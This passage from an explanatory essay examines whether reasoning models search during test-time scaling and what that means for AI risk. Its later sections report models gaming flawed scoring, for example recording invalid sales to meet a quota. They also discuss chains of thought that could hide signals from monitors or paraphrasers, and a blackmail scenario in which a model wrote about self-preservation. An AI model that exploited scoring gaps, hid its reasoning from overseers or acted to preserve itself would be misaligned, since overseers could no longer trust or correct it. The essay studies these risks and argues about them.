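Both columns rise by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in tries, which would look like a straight line on OpenAI's chart. The line is straight because the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty, and each tenfold increase makes one more group of them solvable. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how, with independent sampling, each new problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved, so progress seems to stop at practical compute budgets.

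Accuracy can also rise with thinking on questions that seem to need little search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% without reasoning to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. "Not Effective" in the title refers to having a model that already thinks think for longer.

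### Making one chain longer

Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length of the chain directly, using a method called budget forcing. To shorten a chain, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, so that it had to answer. To lengthen one, they replaced that marker with "Wait" when the model wrote it. They applied this method to s1-32B, which they had made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini.

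In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", continues after "Wait" and finds the third. On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised the model's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off at six extensions, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into loops. In a separate comparison, the model solved one more problem with two "Wait" extensions than with none. It solved no more when the chain was extended with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. These differences are too small to show that "Wait" prompts a better search.

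*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that nearly all of the rise in such curves comes from cutting chains short at the low end. Data in *Budget Internalization* (2026), by Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, show why. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, which already wrote long chains, on 60 AIME problems under different token limits. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, giving no reward to any answer still unfinished at 8,000 tokens.

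| Token limit | Answers finished before training | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 33% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 67% | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 93% | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Before training, accuracy stayed close to the share of answers that the model finished within the token limit. (It is slightly higher in places because the two columns come from separate evaluations.) Accuracy could therefore have risen with the limit only because unfinished answers score zero. To test whether the model could already answer correctly, Zavidnyi and colleagues made it answer when it reached the limit. At 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 8.9 points on AIME. Most of the later text therefore seems to have been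 necessary on the harder mathematics problems. The GPQA figure includes some lucky guesses, since those questions are multiple-choice.

The last column shows the effect of the training limit. The trained model was far better than the original at 8,000 tokens and far worse at 64,000, where it averaged about 6,200 tokens per answer, compared with the original's 27,300. The researchers call this budget internalization, and they also found it in models from Google and Nvidia. For a Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token limit, they removed the end of the chain and added "Wait" up to four times. Accuracy on AIME did not improve, so the training had done more than teach the model to stop early.

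In this case, outcome rewards made the model solve problems in less text and made it less able to benefit from longer reasoning. The training problems also mattered. When the model was trained on easier grade-school problems with the same 8,000-token limit, it lost only 6.8 points at 64,000 tokens. The length of a trained model's reasoning may therefore reflect its developers' compute budget as much as what it learned about searching. R1-Zero's responses also grew abruptly when DeepSeek doubled the model's token limit.

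### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used repeated "Wait"s on three small models distilled from R1. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They consider even the early gain an illusion. In their account, extra thinking spreads a model's answers more widely, which makes it more likely to hit the right one by chance. They represent possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is another bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If the two centers are a distance $d$ apart and $v$ is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

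$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

This is highest when $v = d^2$. If the model's typical answer is 3 units from the right one and the reward has a variance of 1, the best variance for the answers is 8. More variance helps below that point and hurts above it. The researchers found that the model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait"s. But the formula assumes that the typical answer stays fixed, which rules out the possibility that thinking improves it.

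Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested that possibility in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning with different length penalties, producing versions that wrote longer or shorter answers on their own. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

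However, the model's most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where average accuracy did not. The most common answer needn't be a majority. If 40% of answers to a problem agree on the right result and the rest are scattered among many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but an individual answer has only a 40% chance of being right. Longer reasoning made the most common answer right more often while scattering more individual answers away from it, so at least some of the extra text was useful. The scatter could also arise if the models found good solutions and then sometimes abandoned them, though Nohara and colleagues did not examine the chains for this.

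Gema and colleagues created tasks where longer thinking lowers accuracy. In one, the model must count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, despite irrelevant statistics in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When the prompt contained five distractions, the shortest of R1's five answers to each question was right about 70% of the time, and the longest about 30%. The models often reached the simple answer in their reasoning and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the weakness is in judging what is relevant when the prompt contains distractions.

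### When the puzzles get larger

Researchers can also give a model larger problems instead of more tokens. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that started a public argument. They tested models including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs made up of an actor and an agent cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

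On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less, although most were far below their token limits. By the scaling test, this is evidence against the search view.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on such puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, more than a model can list. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they were avoiding a very long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

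The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for solutions with 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed with fewer than 9. The program also shows only that the models knew the standard method, which is a common exercise for programming students.

Small errors could explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 28% with seven (127 moves) and 8% with eight (255 moves). A constant error rate can't explain all of it, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

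More importantly, the Tower of Hanoi does not require search, because a fixed rule determines every move and the solver never has to compare options or backtrack. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately. River Crossing is a better test of search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and Lawsen's objections do not explain that result.

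Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position with each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved back and forth without making progress.

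The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across when the boat held four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It also wrote the most on those puzzles, but still failed often. This is closer to what we would expect from search, since the model wrote more when a solution was harder to find, rather than when the solution was longer.

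All of these models date from 2025. *BeyondBench* (2025) reported a similar failure in a small Qwen model without long reasoning. With seven disks, the model made 22 correct moves and then put a large disk on a smaller one.

### Several attempts or repeated revision

A model can use a fixed amount of compute to make several independent attempts (parallel scaling) or to improve one attempt (sequential scaling). In tiny networks trained on puzzles, the better choice depended on the puzzle. Ghosal and colleagues found that taking the most common of several independent answers beat a single chain extended with "Wait", by up to 22% with a budget of 16,000 tokens. That comparison is biased toward parallel scaling, because extending the chain was already making the answers worse.

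*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison on more recent models. In the parallel method, a model writes three answers, reads them all and picks one. In the sequential method, it writes one answer, criticizes it and revises it if necessary. Each method could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single answer, but the parallel method used more of its allowance. The table gives accuracy and average cost per problem.

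| Model and task | One answer | Three answers and a choice | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mathematics | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) | 80.0% ($0.096) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, mathematics | 51.7% ($0.048) | 50.0% ($0.156) | 50.0% ($0.059) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, programming | 99% ($0.013) | 96% ($0.077) | 98% ($0.017) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, programming | 76% ($0.019) | 75% ($0.080) | 76% ($0.025) |

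Only DeepSeek's model on mathematics gained noticeably from either method, and even its 10-point gain is uncertain with only 60 problems. Revision helped very little, correcting two of DeepSeek's 14 wrong answers, and one of those two had been blank. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, got 95% of the mathematics problems right with one answer each, at $0.103 per problem, so a better model was worth more than extra attempts by a weaker one.

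A search must both generate a correct solution and recognize it, and these are separate abilities. The models were often unable to pick out their own correct answers. Qwen3-Next wrote a correct answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems but chose a correct one for only 30. Across the five models in the study, at least one program was correct in 457 of 500 programming cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests from the question raised this to 453. Much of the difference came from cases where the model named no choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases gave 437.

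Revision works much better when a model has learned to judge its work. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write competition programs, judge whether they are correct, and revise those judged incorrect. On 456 hard problems, a single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and succeeded 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated revision reached about 49%, compared with about 45% for independent attempts ranked by the model's own judgments. Revision levelled off at around 55% with 500,000 tokens.

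These results fit the worked example above, in which a check on partial work helped far more than memory alone. A judgment that finds a specific error gives the model new information about its answer, which a "Wait" does not. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model only to judge programs, then trained it to write them. It reached about 38% accuracy with chains of about 70,000 tokens, while a model without the first stage levelled off at about 33% with chains of similar length. This suggests that better evaluation also improves the search within a single chain. But the first stage also exposed the model to 160,000 candidate programs, so it may have learned some programming from them.

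The same experiments include an exception to the usual pass@k result. Reinforcement learning on writing programs raised pass@256 to about 73%, from just under 60% for a model that had only imitated examples or learned to judge.

### Search by a whole system

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods by running 16 independent threads on each problem. In each thread, the model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If all eight judgments are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise, the controlling program picks one negative judgment at random and the model revises its work, for up to 16 rounds. The controlling program then submits the solution with the most positive judgments.

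The full system solved about 61% of the problems, compared with 46% for GPT-5 at high effort. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, or about 475,000 per thread. The model would reach the same accuracy with 16 single attempts if a perfect judge picked the best one. Those attempts would take about a million tokens, so the system uses roughly seven times as many to make up for imperfect judgment.

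The system clearly searches, but much of the search takes place outside any one chain of thought. The controlling program stores the candidates, passes on the criticism, determines when to stop and selects the final answer. Each chain may contain a search of its own, or it may produce a good guess that the rest of the system then tests, and the final score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The same uncertainty arises when many agents work for hours or days on an open mathematical problem. A correct new proof is strong evidence that the system as a whole searched effectively, since it could not have copied the proof from training data. To tell how much of the search happened within single chains, outsiders would need to know how many agents the developer ran, how long each one wrote, what the agents shared and how the system chose among their results. They would also need a comparison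 in which one agent received the same total number of tokens, or in which the agents saw no judgments of their earlier attempts.

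## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

If a system is good at searching for high-scoring outputs, it will tend to find any that score well without being what anyone wanted. This makes a gap in its scoring different from a gap in the specification for a bridge. A bridge may fail under a rhythm of footsteps that nobody considered, but it does nothing to bring that rhythm about.

This is one reason some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care whether reasoning models search. It also changes what a good test record means, because tests run with a small search can miss flaws that a larger search exposes. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's outputs exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets the top score. A program that samples 16 outputs and returns the best will return the exploit 0.16% of the time, so a developer who checks 100 of its answers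 has about a 15% chance of seeing an exploit. If the program later samples 10,000 outputs from the same model for each answer, 63% of its answers will be exploits.

### How far selection can shift the output

Sampling n outputs and keeping the best one is simple enough that theorists can calculate an upper bound on how far it moves a model from its original behaviour. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each output, then average over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

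To derive the limit, rank all possible outputs from worst to best and spread them evenly from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so the shift is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain, a shift of 0.69 nats however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the sample rarely contains duplicates. *The Asymptotics of Language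 Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses the bound to relate best-of-n to reinforcement learning that penalizes drift.

A small shift can still be unsafe. If one output in ten exploits the scoring, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs will be an exploit 81% of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) discusses this problem as over-optimization, in which selecting harder for an imperfect score lowers true quality.

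No comparable figure is known for search inside a chain of thought. The bound assumes independent samples, an explicit score and a single choice at the end. In a chain, each attempt depends on the earlier ones, the model's evaluations may be implicit or wrong, and nobody can count the candidates that the model considered but didn't write down. There is also no clear baseline, because there is no record of what the same model would have answered without searching.

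Counting the attempts in the text would not solve this, because choosing between partial solutions can be far more powerful than choosing between complete ones. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes this difference. Suppose a text has 100 independent choices, each with a 50% chance of being right. A program that samples whole texts needs about 3.5 million samples, on average, to find one with at least 75 right choices. If the program can score each choice separately, it can draw each one twice and keep the better, which gives 75 right choices on average. Drawing each choice twice shifts the output distribution by about 13 nats, whereas choosing the better of two whole texts shifts it by at most 0.19 nats.

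A reasoning model that judged its partial work well could therefore select much more strongly than its number of attempts suggests. Selection would be weaker if the model ignored its own evaluations, as the four-in-a-row players seemed to do with their deeper lookahead.

### Reasoning models on badly specified tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether models exploit such gaps. Its eight settings let a model score well by doing something nobody intended, such as meeting a sales quota by recording invalid sales.

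Researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained version exploited the settings more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the increase may be larger in coding settings because much of the training used coding tasks.

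Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of reasoning.

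If the models found these exploits mainly by searching in their chains of thought, longer reasoning should have made more difference. The results fit better with a habit learned in training, which a model can apply without much search. But the settings were designed so that even weaker models could carry out the exploits, which left little for extra search to add. Before training, some models also made too little progress in the harder settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

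### "o1 is a bad idea"

Abram Demski's post *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) argues that reasoning models make exact objectives more important. Earlier language models picked up human concepts from text. GPT-4 does not propose killing every living thing when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, even though nobody formally defined the goal. Demski considers these learned concepts good enough for much useful work but "not robust to optimization". A system that searches hard for whatever scores best under a learned concept may find cases where that concept differs from the human one. Relying more on reinforcement learning therefore brings developers closer to having to specify the objective exactly.

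Demski also worries that the chain of thought becomes a worse guide to what the model is doing. When GPT-4 is prompted to reason step by step, any improvement in the answer probably comes from what the steps mean, since nobody has trained it to benefit from its text in any other way. o1's training, however, rewards any text that leads to better answers. The text could improve answers through better reasoning or through wording that affects the model in ways a human reader would miss, and in principle the model could develop a private language.

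Yu and colleagues found that outcome rewards can leave a chain with little influence on the answer, which partly supports this concern. However, text that does nothing is a different problem from text with a hidden function, and the experiments on causal importance did not test for hidden functions.

Several replies in the thread defend readable reasoning. One argues that models like o1 may be safer than the alternatives, provided that their chains still reflect how they reach their answers after training. Another ranks four designs from safest to least safe:

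1. a pretrained model with a little training on human feedback, inside a program that organizes its work
2. a model trained to write long chains, with measures to keep them faithful
3. the same model without those measures, so that its chains drift into a specialized jargon
4. a model that reasons in its activations, without having to put its thoughts into words

The commenter expects capability to increase in the same order, so companies will be tempted to move down the list. In this account, a faithful chain of thought lets developers notice when training has given a model bad goals and try again, but it does not itself give the model good ones.

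One proposed measure is to have another model paraphrase the chain as it is written, which would remove signals hidden in the wording. According to one reply, this works only if the paraphraser varies the wording enough and the text cannot manipulate it. Rewarding chains for being understandable has a similar weakness, because a grader can approve text that reads normally but contains patterns it doesn't detect. Paraphrasing may also reduce accuracy, as it did in von Recum and colleagues' experiment.

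Another commenter doubts that models will lose ordinary language so easily, because backtracking relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence for elicitation supports this, especially Zhang and colleagues' finding that a base model needed few tokens from its trained version. But that model was small, and much longer training could move a model further from its starting point.

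Commenters in the thread also debate how much feedback a model gets. One argues that systems trained with sparse rewards will not be competitive, so practical systems will have goals close to their training tasks. This commenter meant rewards that arrive after a year or more, while the other side also counted chess, where the reward comes at the end of each game. By the chess standard, training on final answers is fairly sparse, and it works. The same commenter notes that superhuman chess programs have not tried to gain power outside the game. The reply is that a language model deals with much of the real world, unlike a chess program, which deals only with a board.

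In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Ryan Kidd first expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to amount to supervising the reasoning process, which would be safer than rewarding outcomes alone. Kidd later edited the post to withdraw this claim and count more such training as bad for safety. The post still describes readable chains as a benefit for oversight, as long as developers don't replace them with reasoning that doesn't use language.

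### Whether search was too expensive to learn

Before reasoning models, some researchers doubted that training would produce search. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that search is less efficient than heuristics and that training strongly favors efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Shah thought it plausible that a model would compare ten plans, or even a million, but that most of the work would then be coming up with those plans.

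Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) makes a related objection to the idea that training favors search because search procedures are simple. The usual measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job. It ignores running time, so a short program that would take billions of years to run still counts as simple. Programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, but a trained network has to work within limited computation.

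After o1 appeared, a commenter called Shah's argument ironic in retrospect, since OpenAI seemed to be using search both in training and in answering questions. o1 weakens the argument because a long chain of thought gives a model far more computation than a single pass through the network, and rewards based only on the outcome don't penalize the model for using it.

But much of the argument still holds, including Shah's claim that proposing good plans is most of the work. In four-in-a-row, the models seemed to choose moves largely through which ones they mentioned. Training also favors efficiency when text is limited, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B. A commenter on Kidd's post argues that search at run time gives quick gains and then levels off, and that further gains require a better model to guide the search. The commenter points out that computers would otherwise have solved chess in the 1960s.

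The same comment suggests that developers can remove the dead ends from successful chains and train the next model on the result. The next model would then reach, without searching, the answers the previous one had to search for. If the earlier search had exploited a gap in the scoring, the later model could learn to use that exploit by default.

The disagreement also depends on what "search" means. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that many skeptics imagine only generate-and-prune search, which proposes complete plans and discards the bad ones. A person who is short on time and planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour, then chooses a store near where they will be. Each constraint rules out many plans without the person having to consider each one.

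A solver can find shortcuts by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If a maze had no walls, the best route to the exit would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to which paths to explore in the real maze. Wentworth argues that such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal, since the same measure helps with many starting points and exits. Training in a varied environment could therefore favor a general search procedure that accepts many different goals.

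If a reasoning model has learned a search procedure that accepts any goal, the procedure can serve a bad one, but researchers who found where the network represents the goal might be able to replace it. Shah doubts that replacing the goal would be enough, because the rest of the system, including the part that proposes plans, might still be adapted to the old one.

So far, there is stronger evidence that reasoning models use generate-and-prune search than that they use constraint-guided search. The gains in the Game of 24 came mainly from extra attempts, and training on Countdown favored checking and backtracking over setting intermediate goals and working backwards. But both are small number puzzles, which suit trial and error, so models may search differently when they write proofs.

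### The comparison with evolution

Evolution selected genes for reproduction, but it produced people who plan for many other goals and often use contraception. Some researchers worry that training could similarly produce a system that optimizes for something its developers did not intend. One critic argued that the comparison would apply only if developers created an inner optimizer whose objective did not include human values, gave it billions of times more optimization power than the training process, and let it run without supervision.

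A commenter later asked whether very long chains of thought on hard problems come close to meeting these conditions. Someone replied that reasoning models differ from animals in two important ways. Training can adjust a model in response to what its chain contains, whereas evolution can't encode what an animal has learned in its offspring's genes. A reasoning model also starts each chain with everything it learned in pretraining, including representations of human values, while an animal has to learn much of what it knows from scratch.

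The first difference is smaller in practice than in principle, since plain outcome rewards do not depend on the content of the chain. But the condition about optimization power is far from met, because a single chain uses a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model. Long chains therefore make the comparison somewhat more relevant than it was for models that answered immediately, but they don't reproduce the imbalance the critic described.

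### Searching, and having a goal of one's own

Arguments about AI risk often combine three claims: that a model searches, that its search serves a stable objective of its own, and that this objective extends beyond the current task. Most research on reasoning traces addresses only the first claim. That claim is enough to raise the worry about gaps in a specification, because a model can find a gap while searching for exactly what the prompt specifies or the scoring rewards.

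A model can search without having a stable objective of its own, because the prompt can supply the objective, as it supplies the target number in Countdown. Even in the Sokoban network, the evidence for search was stronger than the evidence for a separate objective.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests how consistently models fail by dividing their errors into bias and variance. Bias is high when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, as one would expect if it were pursuing the wrong objective. If its wrong answers differ each time, variance is high and the failures look more like industrial accidents. Across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced that share, so the inconsistency may partly reflect what happens when a chain runs long without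 a larger budget. These results are evidence against the idea that a single stable objective causes most errors, but a model could also pursue a stable objective inconsistently.

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, the rate of exploitation fell for every model except one that had rarely exploited the settings before. In the sales task it fell almost to zero. This suggests that the models were mostly responding to what the task seemed to reward, rather than pursuing a high score regardless of what the user wanted. But some exploitation continued despite the instruction, especially in coding, and developers can't forbid exploits they haven't thought of.

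There is much less evidence about objectives that reach beyond the task. Mathematics problems and puzzles give a model almost no opportunity to show such an objective, so better search on them is not evidence that the model has one. Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario offers more opportunity, but the model's sentences about self-preservation hardly affected its decision. That result comes from one fictional scenario, and an objective could influence a model without appearing in its chain of thought.
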